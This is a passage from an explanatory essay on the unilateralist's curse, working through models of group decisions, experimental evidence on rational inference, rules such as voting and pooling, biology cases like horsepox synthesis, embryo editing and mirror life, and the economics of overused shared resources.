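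Rational groups do better in the threshold model than in the yes-or-no model. Five laboratories that use a threshold of 1.13 make fewer mistakes about an initiative worth −1 or +1 than a single laboratory does, whereas five laboratories with yes-or-no signals make more. Estimates on a bell curve vary in strength, so a large group can require an exceptionally favourable one before anybody acts. In the yes-or-no model, a favourable signal never carries odds better than 3 to 1, however many actors there are, so the group has no stronger evidence to wait for. Real evidence about a new virus probably lies between the two, because some findings are stronger than others but few are overwhelming.

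### Whether people make the inference

Bidders in auctions need to make the same inference, but the subjects who bid more aggressively in Kagel and Levin's larger groups seem not to have made it. Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed a general account of this mistake in *Cursed Equilibrium*. They assume that each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. In the laboratory example, such a player would know that its four colleagues usually keep quiet about a virus like this one, but would not treat their silence as evidence about the virus.

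The neglect can be partial. Eyster and Rabin tested a model with a single parameter, which runs from fully rational play to complete neglect of what others' actions reveal. Values with some neglect fitted a broad range of experimental data better than full rationality did. An actor who partly neglects this information may still be cautious enough not to act. The fifth laboratory's best guess is +0.15 if it ignores the silence of four naive colleagues and −0.72 if it takes full account of it. A weighted average of the two is positive only if the first gets more than about 83 per cent of the weight. A laboratory with a higher estimate would go wrong with less neglect.

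Jury experiments give a more favourable picture of people's reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision, varying whether conviction required a majority or unanimity and whether the group could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Naive voters would have followed their private information. Individual behaviour roughly matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory, but the theory predicted group decisions less well.

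A rough match on average does not show that each voter reasoned from being decisive. Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested this in a voting experiment, reported in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*. To reason this way, a voter must imagine the case in which their vote decides the result, then work out what the others' votes in that case reveal. Between 50 and 80 per cent of subjects failed to behave optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Their main difficulty was drawing information from an event they had to imagine.

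Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that players kept making the mistake despite experience and hints about when a vote is decisive. They also made it when they had no private information. These results are a bad sign for a laboratory with a dangerous method. It will probably face the decision only once, without practice, and nobody will prompt it to consider when its choice matters.

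Later work points the same way but does not settle how common the failure is. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, varied the basic jury game and found that many subjects still behaved as though they had conditioned on being decisive. In one variation they largely failed to, perhaps because the other players' strategies were counterintuitive and so hard to learn from. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, compared how people revise their beliefs after seeing a piece of information with how they say they would revise them if they saw it. A rational person would give the same answers in both cases. The subjects' answers differed, partly because they treated hypothetical information as less informative.

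*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) models players who learn from events they have observed but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical ones. If that describes people well, a laboratory that watches four others decide against publishing will learn more readily from their decisions than one that has to imagine them. Secrecy makes such learning harder, because a laboratory that hears nothing cannot tell whether its peers have rejected publication or never made the discovery.

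Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research on federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality, and argues that many people may do the right thing by default. Yet most of the main bidders for the Gulf of Mexico leases bid too high, even though oil companies bid repeatedly and can learn from their results.

### Agreement and different starting points

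Rational actors who can communicate may not need any of this. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if rational actors share a prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be identical. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the posteriors, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

In the example of the five laboratories, the shared prior is centred on zero and carries as much weight as one estimate. Each laboratory's best guess is therefore half its estimate, so announcing the guess also reveals the estimate. The five estimates average −1. Combining them with the prior gives −5/6, or about −0.83, so all five laboratories should settle on that value and none of them would publish.

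Bostrom and colleagues are wary of relying on this theorem. The actors may have no way of learning one another's honest views, and the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. If priors differ, the fifth laboratory can explain away the others' silence by deciding that they saw much the same evidence but were pessimistic about publishing from the start.

The other laboratories' silence can still be informative even if they began more pessimistic than the fifth. Suppose that the fifth laboratory's prior is centred on zero and it believes that the other four began with priors centred on −1. They would then publish only if their estimates were above +1, so their silence is less informative than if they had shared the fifth laboratory's prior, but it still lowers that laboratory's best guess from +0.15 to about −0.31. Their priors would have to be centred on around −2 for their silence to leave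 the guess close to zero. The post likewise argues that identical priors are sufficient for its main result but not necessary. If the fifth laboratory thought that the others would never publish whatever they found, however, it would learn nothing from their silence.

### Groups or naive actors

The post accepts the original result but objects that informal discussion applies it to any group of well-meaning actors, when it holds only for those who naively follow their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues stated this condition. They also proposed a principle of conformity, under which actors in a unilateralist situation should act alone less often, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They list reasoning on the assumption that one's own choice is decisive as one way to comply. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the problem goes away when actors reason well, and how often they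 do.

Disaster becomes nearly certain as a group grows only if its actors are naive. The yes-or-no model shows that rational actors can still face a smaller problem, because none of them can see the others' evidence and any one of them can still act. Pooling their information or voting would remove much of this remaining error, so it comes from how the group makes decisions rather than from faulty reasoning by its members.

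Good reasoning by one member also helps only a little. If four of the five laboratories with 75 per cent accurate signals are naive, the fifth should never publish, but its restraint lowers the chance that somebody publishes a bad paper only from 76 to 68 per cent. The experiments give little reason to expect that all five would reason well without help, so the naive model is probably the safer guide to how a group will behave when it first faces such a decision.

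An actor should also check that its action alone would decide the outcome. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Many others are screening molecules, and this researcher may be the most optimistic. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development are designed to catch such dangers. Passing it on does not put the drug on the market, so a mistake at this stage can do little harm.

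He expects individual caution to matter most where no such later checks exist. His first case is an extreme but improbable harm, such as the escape of a flu virus that researchers have deliberately made more dangerous. Institutions have little experience of such disasters, so actors must rely on theoretical models, which can lead them to very different estimates. A wider spread of errors makes it more likely that somebody badly overestimates the value of going ahead. His other cases are poorly regulated fields, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies that a large company can release to a great many people before any regulator responds. He considers future artificial intelligence an example of all three. He thinks a small company has less reason to worry, because a regulator is more likely to be able to withdraw its product afterwards.

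## Group rules against acting alone, and the objections to them

Actors who reason well can still launch too many harmful initiatives when none of them can see the others' evidence. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would remove the group's bias by having well-meaning actors launch or block initiatives alone less often. The principle addresses only the bias expected before anyone knows how an initiative will turn out, so a group that follows it can still make mistakes.

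Actors can comply by sharing their evidence and reasoning before they form a view. If they cannot talk, they can correct their own beliefs, for example by raising the estimate they require before they act. Or they can keep their beliefs and defer to the group only in what they do. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". A laboratory that defers in this way may still believe that publication would save lives, but not publish because its colleagues voted against it.

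More than one moral theory can support such deference. A rule consequentialist, who judges rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them, could treat it as a moral duty. Someone who believes only that people should promote the common good could adopt it as a practical aid, because it reduces the harm from their own misjudgements.

### The five laboratories under different rules

In the earlier example of the five laboratories, publication is worth −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1. If each laboratory acts alone, at least one publishes 57.8 per cent of the time.

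Suppose instead that they appoint one laboratory to decide for all five. The group then goes wrong only when that laboratory does, which is 15.9 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a norm under which only the tallest person may act. Height is unrelated to optimism, so choosing the decider this way adds no bias.

A majority vote fails only if at least three laboratories make the same mistake. There are ten ways to choose three laboratories out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the chance is

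10 × 0.1587³ × 0.8413² + 5 × 0.1587⁴ × 0.8413 + 0.1587⁵ ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 per cent.

The laboratories do better still if they average their estimates and publish only when the average is positive. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.447. The laboratories would publish only if the average were too high by more than 1, which is 2.24 of these standard deviations and happens 1.3 per cent of the time. Averaging works better than voting because it uses the size of each estimate, while a vote treats +0.1 and +3 the same.

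| Rule for five laboratories | Publishes when the value is −1 | Fails to publish when the value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone on any positive estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each acts alone, but only on an estimate above 1.13 | about 8% | about 5% |
| One appointed laboratory decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Pooled estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone must consent | 0.01% | 57.8% |

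Appointing one laboratory to decide removes the group's bias towards action, because wrongly acting and wrongly holding back become equally common, but the group then judges no better than that laboratory would alone. Voting and pooling also remove the bias, and they use what the other four laboratories know.

The choice of rule matters more when some members judge badly. In the earlier group of four careful laboratories and one careless one, at least one publishes 36.9 per cent of the time if each acts alone. If the careless laboratory is appointed to decide for the group, the risk is still 30.9 per cent. A majority vote cuts it to about 0.1 per cent, because at least two careful laboratories would have to make the same rare mistake.

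No rule for combining opinions corrects a mistake that everyone shares. If half the variance in each laboratory's error comes from a common source, the pooled estimate is wrong 9.8 per cent of the time instead of 1.3 per cent.

### What the rules require

Pooling requires the most communication. Sandberg (2012), in a mailing-list message, *Unilateralist*, defended it as the best choice for perfectly rational actors but granted that it works less well in practice. People often still disagree after seeing the same facts and discussing them. They may not know who else is in their position, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. For example, a laboratory cannot ask whether another group has found its method without revealing that there is a method to find.

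Deferring to an existing law or custom takes less effort. After two studies that some people thought could help someone develop bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse.

Existing institutions can be biased, however, and most laws apply only within one country. Suppose that five countries have five laboratories each, and that each country decides whether to permit publication by a majority vote among its own laboratories. A given country wrongly permits publication 3.1 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five does so 14.6 per cent of the time. With twenty such countries, the figure is 47 per cent. National votes still help a great deal, since at least one of 25 laboratories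 acting alone would almost certainly publish. But a single vote among all 25 would wrongly permit publication only about three times in 100,000.

A wider vote raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among everyone able to launch the initiative, which at least makes the voters fairly easy to identify. They then imagine that two of three such actors are in favour, while almost all of the millions of people affected are opposed. Letting only the three vote seems wrong. It may also skew the result by excluding people who never developed the means to launch the initiative because they judged it a bad idea.

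A group may also have reason to exclude from a vote some of those who can act. In another example, four of five nations agree to abide by a vote on a geoengineering project, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that letting the fifth nation vote may be unfair to the others, who are giving up some of their freedom to decide, and that exclusion might encourage nations to accept the result.

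In the five-actor model, though, excluding the fifth nation from the vote does not change the risk. If the project is worth −1, the fifth nation goes ahead alone 15.9 per cent of the time. When it opposes the project, a majority requires three of the other four, whether or not the fifth has a vote. The total risk is 17.0 per cent either way, compared with 3.1 per cent if all five accept the result. The case for exclusion therefore rests on fairness and on whether exclusion would persuade the fifth nation to join.

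Actors who cannot hold a vote could each imagine one, and go ahead only if they expect a majority in favour. Bostrom and colleagues expect this to help somewhat if the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic, even though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

That condition is hard to meet. With a prior centred on zero, the laboratory that estimated +0.3 would think that each of the others had a 55 per cent chance of having a positive estimate. It would therefore expect a majority to favour publication, and would publish. Imagining a vote would restrain this laboratory only if it knew more about the others, for instance that they had had the method for a year without publishing it.

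### Dissenters and whistleblowers

A norm against acting alone would have restrained many people whom later generations admired. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that, judging by the historical record, it is not at all clear that everyone adopting the norm would have done more good than harm. Much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them.

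Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured the leak, though Ellsberg would have had to guess at this because outsiders cannot vote on a secret. They add that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. They think that this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment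 and that scientists now win prizes for originality, so the curse may be more dangerous there than before.

Hornbein's LessWrong post *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (2020) turns their concession into an argument against the principle. Hornbein points out that the 2013 version of the paper also discussed Galileo, who on one reading of the principle should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the earth moves round the sun. He adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the examples of Ellsberg and Galileo.

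Hornbein mainly argues that strong pressures against acting alone persist today. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their own side and punish dissenters with anything from a missed promotion to execution. Better ways of doing things are also hard to find. Another general reason for caution would therefore slow progress in most fields. In fields that need special care, such as weapons technology, he thinks that people already understand the potential harms and that well-meaning lone actors play at most a minor part. He wants opponents of an initiative to argue from its specific harms.

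The examples make a better case for dissent in general than for acting alone in a unilateralist situation. None of them resembles a well-meaning laboratory deciding whether to release a method that nobody can take back. Schindler and Tubman defied authorities that were not trying to serve everyone, so their opposition was no evidence that rescuing people was wrong. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, noting that most of those who chose not to leak them were involved in the conduct they revealed. Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, and if he had been wrong, his hospital could have dropped the practice with little harm. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a missile warning to be false and did not report an attack, which was closer to restraint than to initiative.

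Hornbein's point about existing pressures is harder to answer. Suppose fear of punishment already stops each of the five laboratories from publishing unless its estimate is above 1.13, the best common threshold. If they then learn about the curse and all raise their thresholds by another 1.13, the chance that somebody publishes something worth −1 falls from about 8 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but the chance that nobody publishes something worth +1 rises to about 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle would make things worse where a group already discourages acting alone. An actor therefore needs to know how strongly the group discourages it to apply the principle correctly.

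Pressure to conform can also damage the judgement that a group rule relies on. Another commenter imagines a population where 90 per cent of people take their opinion from one guru. A majority for that opinion is then hardly better evidence than the guru's word. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own views but combining them before anything important happens.

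### Good actions that nobody takes

In the model of the curse, an actor loses nothing by launching an initiative, whereas a whistleblower may lose a job or go to prison. When a good action harms whoever takes it, the group may do too little. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n actors gains b if anyone acts, but whoever acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each actor would rather act than see nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it.

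Let q be the probability that an actor holds back. An actor who acts gets b − c for certain. One who holds back gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 acts. The two choices are equally good when

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is q^n. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, two actors each act 80 per cent of the time, and both hold back in 4 per cent of cases. With five actors, each acts only 33 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 13 per cent. In a very large group it approaches 20 per cent.

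Adding actors therefore makes a good action less likely if taking it hurts the actor, and a harmful action more likely if taking it doesn't. Agreeing in advance on who will decide helps in both situations, since a designated volunteer has nobody to wait for. A general norm against acting alone helps only with the unilateralist's curse. Among officials who all know of some wrongdoing and each hope a colleague will report it, such a norm would make a report even less likely.

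### Institutions that catch mistakes

Armstrong thinks society already keeps much of the damage from the curse in check. Many cities could afford to start cooling the planet, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Governments have learned to settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, in which they also share their estimates of the benefits. He compares this with the view, associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions and traditions hold collective wisdom about avoiding past dangers.

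He makes a related argument about markets. An entrepreneur whose idea everyone else has rejected will probably fail, so the curse is a fair warning to that person. But society should not necessarily want fewer such attempts, because a market economy depends on people who try ideas that most others think worthless. Courts, politics and universities also set biased people against each other, often with useful results.

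This reply works only where something can catch the mistake, so Armstrong still wants individuals to be cautious about extreme harms, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, he writes, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Scientists had developed these safeguards for ordinary research, and there was no reason to expect them to work when a catastrophe was possible. He thinks companies must take responsibility for the danger themselves where regulators are corrupt or serve the industry they oversee.

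### Recombinant DNA and horsepox

Biologists have repeatedly faced such exceptions. In one case, in mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could jointly discuss its safety. Any laboratory with the technique could have carried on. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on the conditions for resuming work. According to ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, the resulting guidelines influenced American regulation and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

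The main problem in 1974 was uncertainty about the danger, which discussion could reduce. Each laboratory could have gained scientific credit by working through the pause, but the pause was short and companies were not yet selling products made with the technique. The episode shows that a group of scientists can restrain itself by agreement, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

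The horsepox case went differently. In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed to be extinct. Critics feared that the work would make it easier for others to recreate smallpox. Any capable team with enough money could have attempted the synthesis, and once the manuscript existed, any journal willing to print it could have made the method public. Screening by journals is a weak safeguard in such a case because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which leaves the most permissive editor to decide whether it is published.

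Private gain partly explains why this team acted. Lederman headed Tonix, the company that funded the work and hoped to develop a vaccine from it. But people also sincerely disagreed about the risk, since the journal *PLOS ONE* reviewed the security concerns before publishing. As with the hydrogen bomb article, it is still unclear whether publication did more harm than good, so the case is not a proven example of the curse.

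The American government has since taken part of this decision away from individual scientists. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. That category covers several kinds of work that could make a biological agent more dangerous, and includes recreating an extinct agent. The government released the policy on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

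Under the policy, an independent body must review borderline projects before they can receive federal money. Researchers still judge their own proposals first, so an optimistic researcher may classify a dangerous project as harmless. To catch such errors, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless each year.

The policy would not have stopped the horsepox work, which a company funded and a Canadian university hosted. The U.S. government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. For now, it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. Other countries can still decide for themselves whether to allow such research.

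### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. He claimed to have edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The Chinese government changed the law, and he served three years in prison. He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support (Foong 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

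Any team able to edit an embryo and establish a pregnancy could have acted first. A strong taboo restrained most scientists, and in some countries the law did too. He Jiankui went ahead anyway, as one would expect of the person with the most optimistic estimate. But being first also promised fame, and his stated medical aim does not show whether optimism or fame mattered more. The case also differs from the laboratory example in that the direct risk falls on the edited children and their descendants, and one such birth does not force other doctors to follow.

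Imprisonment made repeating the experiment personally riskier, but it came too late to protect the twins. Scientists also tried to strengthen the taboo. In 2019 gene-editing specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

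The organisations repeated their position that November, after reports that companies were trying to make heritable editing acceptable. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the claim that the technology was ready.

By then, three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had shown interest in editing embryos for pregnancies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Preventive raised about $30 million from private investors, according to the Hungarian news report *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (Origo, 2026).

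Using edited embryos to create babies is illegal in the United States, and these companies seem to be doing only research so far. In its launch statement, Origin Genomics promised independent ethical oversight and described its work as solely research. At its laboratory, a reporter for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) saw donated embryos from families with severe inherited disorders. The company uses these embryos to test its editing tools. Tie told NPR that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases that such editing might prevent.

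Private gain probably matters more here than it did in 2018. Tie may sincerely believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, but investors also want a return, and a company that waits ten years could lose the market to one that doesn't wait. Better evidence of danger might change her estimate, but it would not remove that incentive. The start-ups also resemble the fifth nation, since a moratorium agreed by scientific societies does not bind a company that rejects it. The law can bind it at home, but an American ban does not by itself stop a clinic abroad.

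### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. They argued that immune systems, natural predators and most antibiotics might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could cause lethal infections in many species.

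Nobody can yet make such an organism. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) reported no known current attempts, though the EU, the United States and China had all funded projects in the past, some as recently as 2019. Experts estimate that the remaining technical work will take 10 to 30 years. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that progress could make the task cheaper and simpler, allowing more actors to attempt it. An agreement is therefore easier to reach now than later. If only those able to act could vote, there would currently be no voters, which is another reason to include people who have decided not to acquire the ability.

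Error explains the earlier interest in mirror life better than private gain does. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by researchers at the National University of Singapore, reports that several of the scientists behind the warning had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that researchers working toward mirror life had expected it to interact little with natural life. Many of them signed the warning after a deeper discussion.

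This is the clearest biology case of shared information changing the minds of people who might otherwise have gone ahead. It also weakens Hornbein's claim that people already understand the potential harms wherever special caution is needed, because here even the specialists had overlooked them.

The final step, creating mirror bacteria, would also bring little benefit. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. Mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because they resist breakdown in the body, but a company does not need a living mirror organism to sell them.

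Critics of the warning include David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia. He points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses, and he expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. The researchers writing in The Straits Times acknowledge that many of the risks are extrapolations, some of which nobody could confirm without creating the organism. A fair chance that Perrin is right would still be a poor reason to create mirror bacteria, because the benefit would be small and the harm could be permanent if he is wrong.

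Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author of the technical report behind the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". So far there is broad support for restraint but no binding agreement. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a statement from a 2025 conference, held in the spirit of Asilomar, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN board wants a global forum to set clear limits.

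The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have also said that they will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The American policy of July 2026 also bars federal money for creating them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) sets the goal that every actor capable of creating mirror life should choose not to. It argues that containment would be impossible once a viable organism existed, because the knowledge needed to reproduce it could spread quickly. But no global ban exists, and many of the funding restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

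Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Oehm wants a limit well before the final step, so that a small violation does not put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, proposes starting with a global moratorium on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror cells. That would not settle what to do about larger mirror components, which could make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Companies have a private incentive to develop these components, because they keep the profit from the drugs but share the added risk with everyone else.

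## Why shared resources are overused, and when they are not

Companies that develop mirror components face the same incentive as the ten herders, but each herder chose only whether to add one animal. When users can choose how much to take, a short calculation shows how far they exceed the best level and how much they lose as a result.

### The arithmetic of overuse

Suppose that N people share a pasture. User i takes an amount xᵢ, measured in days of grazing, for example, and X is the total for the whole group. The more the group takes, the less each unit earns. Let a unit earn 1 − X after costs, which include the wages the user could have earned elsewhere. User i's income from the pasture is then

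xᵢ(1 − X)

When X reaches 1, the users earn no more than they would in other jobs.

A sole owner of the pasture would earn X(1 − X), which is highest, at 1/4, when X is 1/2. At that point, a little more grazing would earn 1/2 per unit but would reduce the income from the existing grazing by the same amount.

A user who shares the pasture also gains 1 − X from each further unit. That unit lowers the return on everybody's grazing, but the user counts only the loss on their own xᵢ, so they keep adding until 1 − X = xᵢ. The same condition holds for every user, so in equilibrium all take the same amount, x. Since X is then Nx, the condition becomes 1 − Nx = x, which gives x = 1/(N + 1) and total use of

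X = N/(N + 1)

The group's income is N/(N + 1)². The most it could earn is 1/4, so it keeps 4N/(N + 1)² of the possible income.

| Users | Total use (best level: 0.50) | Share of possible income kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4% |

When five users agree on the best total, each takes 0.1 and earns 0.05. If one breaks the agreement, that user does best by taking 0.3, which raises their income to 0.09 and cuts each other user's to 0.03. When all five take the amount that is best for themselves given what the others take, each takes 1/6 and earns about 0.028.

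Every user in this example knows how much the pasture can bear, correctly predicts what the others will do, and chooses the best response.

Restraint by one user achieves little. Suppose one of the five goes back to taking 0.1 while the others remain selfish. The grass improves, so the other four graze more, and their increase cancels four fifths of the reduction. The restrained user's income falls to 0.018, while each of the others' incomes rises to 0.032.

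Concern for others works much better if everybody has some. If each of the five users gave the others' income half as much weight as their own, the group would keep 94 per cent of the possible income, and a group of twenty would keep 90 per cent. Their concern does not have to be complete, but users need some assurance that their neighbours share it.

### From Lloyd to Hardin

Lloyd described the shift from 1/2 to N/(N + 1) in words in 1833. He wrote that an enclosed pasture has a "point of saturation" beyond which no prudent owner adds to his stock. A common has one too, but the point would move at once if the owners of several fully stocked fields combined them into a single common.

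Fisheries later became the standard example. In *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, Karpoff (2021) says the earliest clear statement of the problem he could find is in a 1919 report on overfishing in Alaska by two American government biologists. They saw that a cannery owner who left fish to spawn would not save them: "Whatever he spares for spawning purposes, his competitors will thankfully accept".

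The economist H. Scott Gordon turned this into a theory in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He focused on economic rent, the income a resource yields beyond the cost of the labour and equipment used to exploit it. If anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving as long as the average boat covers its costs, so competition eventually uses up the whole rent. In the model, this happens as N grows very large and X approaches 1. Gordon thought this explained why fishermen were not wealthy, although they worked one of the richest resources in the world.

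Anthony Scott added in 1955 that a sole owner with the right to exclude others would stop much sooner, when another day's fishing would add no more to the value of the catch than it cost. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that economists usually credit Gordon and Scott, not Hardin, with the modern theory.

Hardin made the argument famous, but his main subject was human population. He wrote that the herder is locked into a system that compels him to enlarge his herd "without limit". That goes further than Lloyd's argument or the model, in which selfish users stop at N/(N + 1), when they are poor but some grass is left. This result does not apply to a resource that collapses once use passes a tipping point. Hardin dismissed appeals to conscience because, he argued, people who heeded a call to have fewer children would leave fewer descendants than those who ignored it. He instead favoured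 "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of those affected.

Karpoff argues that shared resources are wasted because nobody has an exclusive right to them, and that Hardin misidentified the cause. He says that even two users can waste part of a resource's value, for instance by racing each other to the best fishing spot, and that they can do so without exhausting it. The model supports him on both points, since two users lose 11 per cent of the possible income on a pasture that still has grass. It also partly supports Hardin, because the loss grows quickly with the number of users.

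The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. According to Karpoff, Hardin's view encourages governments to prescribe how people work, including the length of fishing boats and the mesh size of nets. Karpoff prefers clear rights, such as catch quotas that fishers can trade. A tax could also reduce use to the best level. With five users, the right tax is 0.4 per unit, which equals the loss that a further unit causes the other four.

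But each user would then take 0.1 and keep only 0.01 after tax, less than the 0.028 they earned from the overused pasture. They gain only if the government returns the revenue to them. Users may therefore have good reason to resist the tax, even though it makes the group as a whole richer.

Karpoff cites the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that private rights develop when the losses from sharing a resource exceed the cost of defining and enforcing those rights. Rights are easier to enforce over a field, which a farmer can fence at low cost, than over the atmosphere, which no one can fence.

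### Why large groups find it hard to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) made the general argument that cooperation is harder in larger groups. When people would all benefit from a joint effort, each receives only part of the benefit from their own contribution, and that part tends to shrink as the group grows. Large groups are also harder to organise, and their members are less likely to notice who is shirking. Olson therefore expected large groups to fail unless they could coerce their members or offer rewards only to contributors.

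He allowed for an exception, which he called a privileged group. One member of such a group gains so much from the common effort that it would undertake that effort alone if necessary. The others can then benefit without contributing.

Olson's argument also applies to enforcement. Reporting a neighbour who grazes too many cattle is a volunteer's dilemma, because the herder who reports risks a quarrel while everyone shares the better grass. Users who cannot restrain their grazing may therefore fail to police it too, which seems to leave only an outside authority to enforce limits.

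Repeated dealings can also prevent overuse. Suppose the five users graze together every year and agree to take 0.1 each. If anyone takes more, all five permanently return to selfish use. A user who cheats gains 0.04 in the first year and loses about 0.022 in every later year. Users are therefore better off keeping the agreement if they value next year's income at 64 per cent or more of this year's. With twenty users, the threshold rises to 85 per cent because the gain from cheating is larger relative to the gain from cooperating.

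In theory, users can maintain an agreement to limit their use without an outside enforcer if they are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other and can detect cheating. The agreement is still fragile, because a single lapse ends it for good.

### Open access and common property

Hardin had pictured a pasture open to all. In 1975, the economists Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop objected that their colleagues had confused common property with open access. Under open access, anyone may use a resource, and no owner or rule limits how much they take. Common property belongs to a defined group, which can exclude outsiders and set limits for its members.

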